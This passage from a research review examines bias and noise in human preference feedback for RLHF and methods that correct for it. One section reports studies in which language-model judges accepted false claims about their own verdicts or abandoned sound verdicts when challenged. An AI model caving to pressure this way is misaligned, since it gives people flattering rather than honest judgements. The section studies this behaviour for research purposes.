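Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is a better sign of instability. If everyone had the same preferences and all the pairs were equally hard, that rate would mean each person picks the better answer about 67% of the time. People choosing between gambles are much more reliable than that, although some of the disagreement over labels must reflect real differences in taste.

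Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing some of the dataset's labels and training two small reward models on the result. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers. The noisy-rational formula predicts something similar. If annotators choose A 88% of the time, randomly reversing a sixth of their labels lowers that rate to 75% and the inferred reward gap from 2 to about 1.1, but A still has the higher inferred reward. A lower β would have the same effect.

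Two of Wu's other results are less reassuring. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Wu suspects that annotators' choices are least stable in these close cases, although the evidence comes from AI judges, not the 50 participants. And when half the labels were reversed, so that they contained no information, the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores. A model trained only on noise may therefore still have a bias of its own.

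### Rating the same thing twice

Wu's participants saw each pair only once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets with 100-point scales for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a request is. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

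| Dataset | Pairs of similar items | Inconsistent pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 20% | 24 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 36% | 16 points |

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20% unless a minority of consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs. In that case, many of the individual rates must be based on very few ratings.

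In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person scored a chatbot's polite response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion. They classify another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, an annotator scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers found that trivial content always produced non-attitudes, but this follows largely from their definitions, since they treat trivial content as a sign that the annotator had no preference.

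Inconsistency matters more in ratings of harm than in ratings of greetings. If someone rates a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next, a developer could reasonably ignore it, because the errors should average out and misjudging a greeting does little harm. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. Annotators' ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the reworded version.

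Three pairs of requests are limited evidence about wording, even with 281 observations. The two reactor requests are also equivalent only to someone who understands reactors. The second was about how to maximise power output, which may sound like ordinary engineering to a layperson, but it also involved suppressing the automatic shutdown. An annotator who missed the danger lacked knowledge, so a reminder to be consistent would not have helped her.

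If a developer removes the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful changes for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only noise, the two halves should have had about the same average.

That difference may be partly an artefact of the scale. An annotator who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 can hardly ever differ from herself by 15 points, so she will count as consistent whether she is careful or merely severe. Someone who uses the whole scale has more room to contradict herself, so filtering could remove some of the more discriminating annotators. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts. When five annotators split three to two, dropping two at random reverses the majority 30%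 of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, but their result shows that a data-cleaning decision that a developer might consider routine can change the verdict on nearly one request in five.

People's demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost nothing about who was inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

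Working conditions might matter more than who the annotators are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain, such as from reading about abuse and self-harm all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They make five predictions and describe a plan for testing them, but have not measured the effect. Most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderators, who do related but different work.

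Their arithmetic is useful whether or not the hypothesis is right. Suppose annotators make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer. They then choose it in 53% of all comparisons instead of 50%, and the inferred reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. Hiring more people under the same conditions does not reduce that gap. Shared conditions also make ordinary noise average out more slowly. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their answers are about as informative as those of 48 independent people.

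### False beliefs about the task

The clearest experimental evidence is about what annotators believe. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, randomly assigned 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University, to different information about the same game. In the game, an elf has to cross a grid to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Participants first saw the grid as either dry grass or ice and snow. Half then read that the ground was stable, and the other half read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw the elf move, so they could not find out which was true.

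Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge, and then gave feedback in three ways. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that stopped the elf and forced it to plan again. The obstacles stood in for an off switch. For all three types of feedback, the researchers calculated how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery and for stable ground.

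People who read that the ground was stable rated the edge as less dangerous, by 1.3 standard deviations if they had seen grass and 0.9 if they had seen ice. Their feedback also shifted about one standard deviation towards the routes that suit stable ground, with no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. Switching from comparisons to corrections would therefore not protect a learner from its teachers' false beliefs.

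The researchers estimated that the measured change in belief accounted for a little over half of the shift in feedback among people who had seen grass and about a third among those who had seen ice. Some participants may have just done what they thought the instructions called for. A single question about slipping is an imperfect measure of belief, so the true share could be higher. The instructions were also blunt, and real misunderstandings are usually subtler.

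Given what they had been told, these participants were right to avoid the edge. But a learner will misinterpret their behavior if it assumes that they know the truth. In the study's model of the game, a player loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall, and on slippery ground a tile beside a hole carries a one-in-three chance of falling. Someone who believes the ground is slippery will take six extra moves to avoid one such tile, because stepping on it would lose her about 33 points on average. A learner that models the ground as stable can't explain the detour by the risk of falling. It will infer that she dislikes being near holes or prefers long routes, and it will keep taking long routes for her on safe ground.

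Shaheen and colleagues' experiment suggests that an illusion of control would also affect feedback if annotators had one, but it doesn't show that annotators have one.

Annotators can have mistaken beliefs about the AI system as well as the task. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and avoided obstacles, and another group a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

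People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the competent car did (p = 0.015). The difference was modest. For a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, the person who had seen the crash would give the more cautious answers about two times out of three. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

This evidence is weaker than that from the elf experiment. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analysed only 138, mostly because the others failed attention and data-quality checks. They also used only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence. A video of a crash could change which answers people feel confident about, so selecting the confident ones could create or exaggerate a difference between the groups.

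Annotators may be right to consider such beliefs. A short road along a cliff is a good choice for a car that drives perfectly but a bad one for a car that will learn to imitate the drive imperfectly. Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should judge an action by what the trained system will be able to do, not by what a perfect driver would do. In their simulations, a system that acted at random half the time did better when its simulated teacher knew this than when the teacher assumed perfect control (an average score of −7.4 against −8.5). There were exceptions, such as a system that acted at random 10% of the time and did better with a teacher who assumed perfect control (3.1 against 1.5).

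General attitudes to AI may have a similar influence. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who checked labels suggested by an AI system. Those with more negative views of AI changed more labels, including correct ones, while those with more favourable views missed more mistakes. The sceptics were more accurate overall. The link with attitudes is only a correlation, and more than half of the annotators did not answer the survey about their attitudes. The system's early performance had no strong, lasting effect on the annotators, which is evidence against one plausible form of anchoring.

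### Teaching people to fit the model

If people's choices don't fit the assumptions built into a learning algorithm, a developer can change the assumptions or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants watched pairs of short clips from a delivery game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

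A learner will infer the wrong rewards from some good choices if it is built on the usual assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose that in one clip the van makes three moves away from its destination and collects two coins, and in the other it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none. The first clip scores −1 and the second −3. But the van in the first clip now has six more moves to make than the van in the second, so its driver has made worse decisions and will finish 4 points behind. A person who prefers the second clip is therefore choosing well, even though its sum is lower.

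When nobody tried to influence them, participants' choices matched the quality of the decisions more closely than the sum of the rewards. The standard assumption can therefore fail even when the people giving feedback are unbiased. The researchers then tried to shift people's choices towards one measure or the other.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved choices towards the sum of rewards? | Moved choices towards the quality of decisions? |
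|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure with each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Displaying the figures is impractical outside an experiment, because a developer who already knew the rewards would not need feedback. Teaching is more realistic, but the lesson about decision quality did not carry over to a second game. People in that group reported more difficulty concentrating, so the calculation may have tired them. They may also have had less to learn, since they already tended to judge by decision quality.

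Rewording the question takes almost no effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards the sum of rewards. But rewording can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question designed to make people consider where the van ended up had no significant effect of that kind. Instead, it made their choices fit the quality of decisions better.

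Most of these groups had only nine or ten members. Each person typically made 50 choices, and the significance tests compare individual choices, so one or two unusual participants could strongly influence the result. Larger experiments could easily overturn the findings on wording.

Getting people to conform did not always help the learner either. The researchers successfully taught people to compare sums, but a learner that used those people's choices performed worse than one that used untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the limited information that sums provide about the underlying rewards.

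Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend their methods to change how people express their preferences, not what they want. Their experiments can't test whether the methods do this, because they told participants how many points everything was worth. Real annotators have their own views about what makes a good answer, and the same training might replace those views with the developer's. Asking about immediate outcomes could also make a present-biased annotator even less attentive to later ones.

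### Replacing people with AI judges

Many developers now use language models instead of human annotators to compare answers. Models cost much less and don't get tired. It is unclear whether models are also less biased, and most of the evidence comes from ones that newer models have replaced.

Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers from the same dataset. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and the experimenter then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original choice was still in the text they were given. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without reasons, four models became significantly easier to mislead. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 52% of the false claims,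 up from 1.5%.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the experimenter correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. Some switching is reasonable when two answers are close, but if a model nearly always switches, its final verdict adds little to the opinion of the person who challenged it. A developer can avoid this by asking for the model's verdict once and not challenging it. The pressure is harder to avoid when the text under review contains an opinion about its own quality.

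In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether models share human biases. Seven models from four companies made managerial decisions in 30 scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias. A score of 1 means the largest possible shift in the direction expected of people, and −1 means the largest possible shift in the opposite direction.

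| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability (judging by the examples that come to mind) | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |

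Only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment ran in the opposite direction in all seven models. However, each bias was tested with five scenarios, and only the results for anchoring and framing remained significant after Kraishan corrected for the number of tests. The models overcorrected for framing, whereas an ideal judge would be unaffected by it, and a developer who checked only for the human pattern would have missed this.

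Kraishan notes that someone who maximised the average payoff would get the same negative score for loss aversion on these scenarios, so the score may reflect good choices rather than a reversed bias. A model that chose this way would still be a poor substitute for annotators if the aim were to learn how people feel about losses.

Letting the models reason more before they answered did not reliably reduce any of the biases. Telling them to restate the numbers in the question lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about 0.015 on average, and the result just missed statistical significance. The models in this study chose between business options rather than judging other systems' answers, so the scores may not apply when models work as annotators.

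Researchers have tried to measure the illusion of control in models, but not in annotators. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the benchmark that supplied Kraishan's scenarios, tells a model that an organisation has hired it to supervise an activity that usually succeeds half the time. It may add that the model knows the activity well or can run it as it likes. Any estimate of success above 50% then counts as an illusion. This test can't distinguish an illusion of control from a sensible belief in experience, because a supervisor who knows the work well might really do better than average. Langer's office workers, by contrast, could do nothing to improve their odds in a lottery.

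A model used as a judge could do more damage than human annotators even if its biases are smaller than a typical annotator's. Biases that vary between annotators largely cancel out, but when one model makes all the comparisons, they all share its biases. A panel of models from different companies would help with biases peculiar to one model, but not with anchoring, which pulled all seven models in Kraishan's study the same way.

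## Simulated learners with biased teachers

Experiments on annotators can show that a belief or a wording changes people's feedback, but not how far a learner ends up from what people want, because nobody knows a real person's reward function. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers would have to interpret the answers and would never find out if they were wrong about which biases affected those answers. Researchers also cannot recruit someone with exactly one bias of a chosen strength.

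Researchers therefore simulate people. They write down a reward function, compute how someone with a given bias would act on it, show the learner only the actions, and compare the reward function it infers with the original. Rohin Shah and colleagues had done this for several biases in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, but to test one learning method. Chan and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of how the type and strength of a bias affect what a learner can infer.

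The simulations used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, in which each action led to one of two states. Three states carried rewards, each at one of four levels, which gives 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw up to 30 moves and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation errors could not affect the results. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that considers all 64 equally likely has a log loss of 4.2. Giving the true one a 50% chance lowers this to 0.7, and giving it a 0.1% chance raises it to 6.9.

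### When a biased person reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the right model of the person could do better with a biased person than with a rational one. This was true for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. They count decision noise as a bias, and the result held for it too. They had expected a perfectly rational person to be the best teacher.

Suppose a person can take a reward or leave it. A rational person takes it every time, whether it is worth 1 or 3, so her choices show only that she wants it. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% if it is worth 3, so an observer who sees enough of her choices can work out the reward's size. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments an observer can learn everything about a noisy-rational person's reward function from her behaviour, but nothing about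 a rational person's.

Their driving task shows how short-sightedness can have the same effect. A driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and the learner must infer which of four weights she puts on speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges in much the same way whatever the weight. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she still merges when she cares little about speed, but when she cares a lot she tries to overtake the car in front and leaves the road. The last column of the table converts the log loss into the probability given to the true weight, which would be 25% for a pure guess.

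| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But the learner in this experiment had exact information about how far ahead the driver planned, which no learner has about a real driver.

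The result also shows each bias at its best, because the main statistical comparison used the most helpful strength of each. Many strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. Some of the most helpful strengths describe very unusual people. For the illusion of control, the most helpful setting was an exponent of 0.1, at which someone who faces true odds of 90% to 10% believes they are about 55% to 45%. That person thinks her actions hardly matter, which is the reverse of an illusion of control.

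The optimist who helped the learner most had an ω of 3.16. On the frozen lake, a walker this optimistic would feel almost certain of slipping onto a reward of 4 when the chance was 10%. She would risk the hole to get near the larger reward, which reveals which reward is larger, while a rational walker would avoid the hole whichever one it was. People in the three-box experiments overestimated by a few percentage points on average, and optimism that mild would reveal much less.

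### When the learner has the wrong model

Chan and colleagues then gave the learner the standard noisy-rational model, with β at 10, whatever the person's actual bias. The learner's inferences became so poor that it could have done better by ignoring the behaviour. In one example, a walker on the frozen lake looks at most four steps ahead, so she sees only the nearby reward and goes to it. A noisy-rational walker would do that only if the nearby reward were almost as good as the distant one, so the learner infers that it is.

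A learner can do worse than guessing because a high β makes it draw strong conclusions from each choice. Suppose a biased person picks an action that is worse by 0.5 under her true reward function. At β = 10, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.7%. If a false reward function rates the two actions equally, it gives the choice a probability of 50%. This one choice therefore shifts the odds towards the false function by a factor of about 75, and the learner may see 30 such choices.

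The learner did not need a perfect model to avoid this, and knowing roughly the type of bias often helped more than knowing its strength. In many cases the learner beat the standard model when it knew the type of bias but had the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, treating a person who plans a fixed number of steps ahead as one who discounts the future too steeply, or the other way round.

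A simpler remedy is to keep the standard model but lower β. At β = 0, the formula makes every choice equally likely, so the learner keeps its initial beliefs and cannot do worse than a guess. Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this helps in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Simulated people first gave feedback on four tasks with known rewards, and the learner estimated β from this feedback. They then gave feedback on a task with unknown rewards. The score was regret, the reward lost by acting on the learner's estimate instead of the true reward function.

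When the feedback was demonstrations, fitting β gave lower regret than fixing it at 1 for people who were myopic or who attended only to extremes. It made no difference for optimists. Even where it helped, a learner with the true model of the bias often did much better. Roughly the same β fitted myopic people whatever their reward function, so an estimate from one task carried over to the next. For optimists, the best β changed with the reward function, and the formula did not fit the behaviour of extreme optimists well under any reward function.

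Ghosal and colleagues advise setting β too low rather than too high, because a low β only makes the learner slower to reach a conclusion. The best kind of feedback also depends on β. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable and less informative when they were not, perhaps because someone who picks almost at random from all possible routes will usually pick an uninformative one.

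Seven real people then did the same kind of task with slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the learner's inferences from their demonstrations and did not worsen its inferences from their comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The controls probably caused most of their errors, so the result is weak evidence about psychological biases.

### Learning the bias from data

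Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias itself. Their learner used a neural network to represent how a person turns rewards into actions. In one version, the network trained on 7,000 small grid worlds where it was given the rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The simulated people were an optimal planner, five biased ones and a noisy version of each. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a planner could collect using the learner's estimate of the rewards.

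| Simulated person | Exact planning, bias and noise ignored | Network that assumes a noisy-rational person | Network that learns the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Hyperbolic discounter who does not foresee temptation | 96.1% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Myopic | 87.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Overconfident about the likeliest outcome | 97.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| The same hyperbolic discounter, with noise | 47.7% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
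| Overconfident, with noise | 8.7% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

When both methods used the same kind of network, learning the bias did about ten points better on average than assuming noisy rationality. But the network planned poorly, and for every person who made no random errors, an exact planner that ignored the bias did better than the network that had learned it. Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing exact planning with a network hurt performance more than learning the bias helped, and that the approach will need better planning networks to become practical.

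Another version, which had no known rewards to train on, began with a network that imitated optimal planners and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. It earned 86.4% on average, but only 2.6% when Shah and colleagues left out the optimal starting point. Yet the version without that starting point predicted behavior better. In new grids it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that had recovered most of the rewards. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that a learner can predict a person well and still be wrong about nearly everything she wants.

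### Why the results seem to conflict

In Shah and colleagues' grids, an exact planner that ignored hyperbolic discounting still collected 96% of the reward. Chan and colleagues found that ignoring a bias could be worse than learning nothing. Part of the difference comes from how the studies scored learners. Shah and colleagues measured the reward collected, and in a grid with one best square, a learner that finds that square can be wrong about all the others and still collect almost all the reward. Chan and colleagues used log loss, which penalises any doubt about the true reward function, including doubt that would not change any decision.

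The reward a system collects is the more relevant score if the system will act only in settings like those it has observed. In new settings, errors in what it learned that made no difference before may start to matter. For example, someone who always walks to the nearest café gives an assistant enough information to direct her there tomorrow, but perhaps not enough to choose a restaurant for her in another city.

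A nearly correct model of how people choose can, in the worst case, still lead to a reward function that is far from correct. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. For any set of observed choices, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward function is very far from the learner's estimate. The proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model only at the exact actions the learner observed.

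They also prove a more hopeful result for people whose choices respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, once an option has become less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become more attractive as that reward rises further. For such people,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between model and person.

The divergence measures how much the model's choice probabilities differ from the person's, averaged over the situations she encounters. Halving it halves the largest possible error. The constant c is larger when the observed choices make it easier to tell reward functions apart.

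This does not contradict Chan and colleagues, because treating a short-sighted walker as a careful planner is not a small error. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give a second formula for an upper limit on the divergence when a person has false beliefs about the odds. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a total error of one percentage point in those beliefs gives a limit of 400, which excludes almost nothing.

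Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grid worlds and a simulated moon landing, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as they increased the bias. They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model from near-perfect piloting towards the way these people flew, its estimate of where the pilots were trying to land steadily improved.

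However, the learner had only one number to estimate, and the researchers combined all ten people into a single pilot. They also assumed that the right model would identify the reward function uniquely, but Skalse and Abate's result on hyperbolic discounting shows that it may not.

In theory, an inexact model of evaluators' beliefs can be enough to correct for their false beliefs about what an AI system has done. In an early experiment, evaluators who watched a video sometimes thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could treat their approval as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove that a model with errors in its details can still suffice if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the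 true model allows and leaves no ambiguity about the values. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model but have not tested this.

### Lowering β for suspicious choices

A single β for each person treats her good and bad judgements alike. Tiffany Horter and colleagues instead vary it from choice to choice in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A language model reads the question, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets β for that comparison:

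β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that the judge considers 10% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.98, and one it considers 90% likely to be biased gets 0.02. A reward model is trained on all the comparisons using these β values, and a language model is then trained to score highly on the reward model.

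Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses a sound answer. With β fixed at 1, the reward model learns to score the biased answer 1.1 higher (the natural logarithm of 3). With the two β values above, each biased choice initially has about 1/55 of the influence of the sound one. The one trusted annotator then outweighs the three suspected of bias, and the reward model learns to score the sound answer about 3.6 higher.

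Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions. One has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The other covers 29 biases and comes from the large benchmark that supplied Kraishan's scenarios. The researchers used no annotators. They paired the right or least biased answer to each question with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred in three of every four comparisons.

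Before this training, the language model gave the less biased answer 42.4% of the time on the large benchmark. The table shows the results after training.

| Biased labels for each sound label | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better, because they discount sound and biased choices equally. On the smaller set, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. Its score was not significantly better than the untrained model's, but only 21 questions were left for testing. The training did not noticeably reduce accuracy on a general test of truthfulness.

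These effects are large, but they depend on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the method improved on the fixed β by more than 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was usually wrong, and corrected for this by reversing its scores on those types. They chose the values of k and θ that best separated the right answers from the biased ones.

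The adjusted β therefore doesn't really measure how reliable a person is, because it depends on which answer she picked. The same person answering the same question gets a high β for one answer and a low β for the other. If the true gap were 2, the formula would give the sound answer a probability of 88% and the biased answer 49%, which add up to more than 100%. In effect, the method uses a language model to determine which human judgements to trust.

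That may be sensible for the gambler's fallacy, where there is a right answer, but it is much harder to defend for a refusal to risk $100, which might reflect a bias or a preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people less rational. But the evidence is much stronger for some biases than for others, so this reply doesn't justify the method in general. A judge trained on many textbook accounts that present loss aversion as settled might discount the choices of people who simply dislike a bet.

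The constructed labels also don't show how often the problem arises. People could plausibly make three biased choices out of four on a question designed to trick them, but probably not when comparing ordinary chatbot answers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates teachers whose errors depend on features of what they are judging, and tests a method designed for errors that are equally likely everywhere. It leaves how often non-experts make feature-dependent errors to future studies.

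### Objectives borrowed from prospect theory

Some developers use prospect theory to design the training objective rather than to correct people's feedback for a bias. They model the objective on how people value gains and losses, expecting this to produce answers people will value more. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only a verdict of good or bad on each answer, which is cheaper to collect than a comparison between two.

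In this method, the counterpart of a sum of money is r, the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since training began. The reference point z is roughly the average of r over the answers the model now gives. Training tries to increase these values:

value of a good answer = w₁ × logistic(s × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = w₂ × logistic(s × (z − r))

A good answer gains value as it becomes more likely relative to the reference point, and a bad one as it becomes less likely. The number s, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call β, controls how quickly the curve flattens. It is not the rationality parameter. The weights w₁ and w₂ take the place of λ. Once training has separated good answers from bad, a loss counts w₂/w₁ times as much as a gain.

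By default both weights are 1, so a method named after Kahneman and Tversky has no loss aversion unless a developer adds it. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried other weights with one model:

| Weight of a loss relative to a gain | School mathematics | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| 1 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 30.5% |

A value close to the traditional human λ did badly on both tests, although on a programming test both alternatives scored slightly above the default. After allowing for unequal numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving gains between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of losses. For tasks such as avoiding toxic language, they suggest that losses may need more weight. These recommendations are based on test scores and practical aims, so they depend little on the dispute over whether people's λ is 1 or 2.

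The method scored 53.5% on the mathematics test, compared with 40.0% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which is a popular method that learns from pairs of answers. But this result doesn't show that it succeeds because it resembles human psychology. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so an answer that someone labelled good but that the model has made very unlikely has little influence on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from mislabelled examples, at the risk of ignoring correct ones that are hard to learn. That property might be useful for reasons unrelated to prospect theory.

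In a successor, *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add probability weighting to explain why training on a model's own fresh answers usually works better than training on a fixed collection. They argue that people judge a model by what they think it is likely to produce, and that fresh answers come closer to that perceived distribution. Their method imitates the distribution with any data by regularly updating the older copy of the model used for comparison and limiting how much any one word's change in probability can affect training.

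*AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Ethayarajh works, reports that a model trained on fixed data beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in just over 15% of comparisons. With the two changes, it won roughly 25%, about as many as a model trained on fresh answers, and in some cases the training was more than six times faster. Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a related combination of methods.

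The psychological explanation is less well supported than the results. Most of the improvement came from updating the standard of comparison, not from the limits that represent probability weighting. The changes also helped with mathematics problems that a program marks right or wrong, where human perception should not matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may matter even for these problems because models reason in human language, but they acknowledge that they only assume prospect theory applies to what a model writes.

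One reason to doubt that assumption is that the weighting curve, which gives rare outcomes too much weight, comes from experiments in which people read the odds. A chatbot's users learn how likely each answer is by using it, much like the people who sampled from unlabelled boxes, and those people acted as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight.
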